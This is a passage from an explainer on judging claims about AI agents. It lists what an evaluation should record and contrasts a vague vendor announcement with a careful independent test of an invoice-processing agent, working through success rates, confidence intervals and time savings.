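- the total cost, including people's time
- who paid for the evaluation, and who could change the text

This takes little extra work, because a competent evaluator needs to record all of it anyway. NIST reports that many organizations, mostly in industry, expect standard AI documentation to take less time and effort than today's varied documentation.

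The page leaves out the logs, which are harder to share. A developer can let an outside evaluator read a random sample of them in confidence, then publish the evaluator's conclusions, including any the developer dislikes. Test tasks can stay secret too. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a program in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment. Readers still have to trust the evaluator, but that is better than relying on the developer's word.

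### Two invented reports

Both of the following reports are invented.

In the first, a software company announces that its agent "processed a customer's entire month of supplier invoices overnight, with no human involvement and 98% accuracy".

The claim is unclear. "Processed" could mean that the agent read the invoices, entered them in the accounts or paid them. The 98% could refer to invoices or to single entries. If each invoice has ten entries, and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time independently of the others, it gets about 82% of invoices completely right. The company chose the customer, presumably after seeing the result, and doesn't say how many other customers tried the agent. "No human involvement" may leave out the month of preparation before the night of the run. The claim comes with no grader, cost figure, log or repeat run to examine.

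If this customer was the best of ten, the announcement should hardly change anyone's opinion of the agent. It isn't evidence that the agent is bad either. An interested buyer should ask for the missing numbers or arrange a trial.

In the other invented report, the finance manager of a wholesaler, who has no ties to the agent's maker, tests a named version of an invoice agent. Before the test, she draws 60 invoices at random from the previous month's 2,400. A run succeeds if every entry matches what two bookkeepers had agreed on. After five practice invoices, which she reports separately, the agent gets one attempt at each of the 60, without help. It gets 54 right. Of the other six, it flags four as doubtful and enters two wrongly without warning. Each run costs 40 cents, and an outside accountant reads all the logs. A week later, she repeats the test on the same invoices. The agent gets 55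 right, including 51 that it got right the first time.

The first round gives a success rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 80% to 96%. Entering an invoice by hand takes six minutes, so all 60 would take 360 minutes. Checking an invoice takes two minutes, so checking all of the agent's work and redoing the six failures by hand takes 156 minutes. Even if the true success rate is 80%, the work takes 192 minutes, so the wholesaler can use the agent for drafts with some confidence.

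The evidence doesn't support letting the agent work unchecked. Two unflagged mistakes in 60 invoices are compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 11.5%, or between 10 and about 280 wrong entries a month. The repeat doesn't narrow this range much, because it used the same 60 invoices. The manager would need to test several hundred new invoices, and she can collect those results from the checks her staff are still doing on the agent's work.
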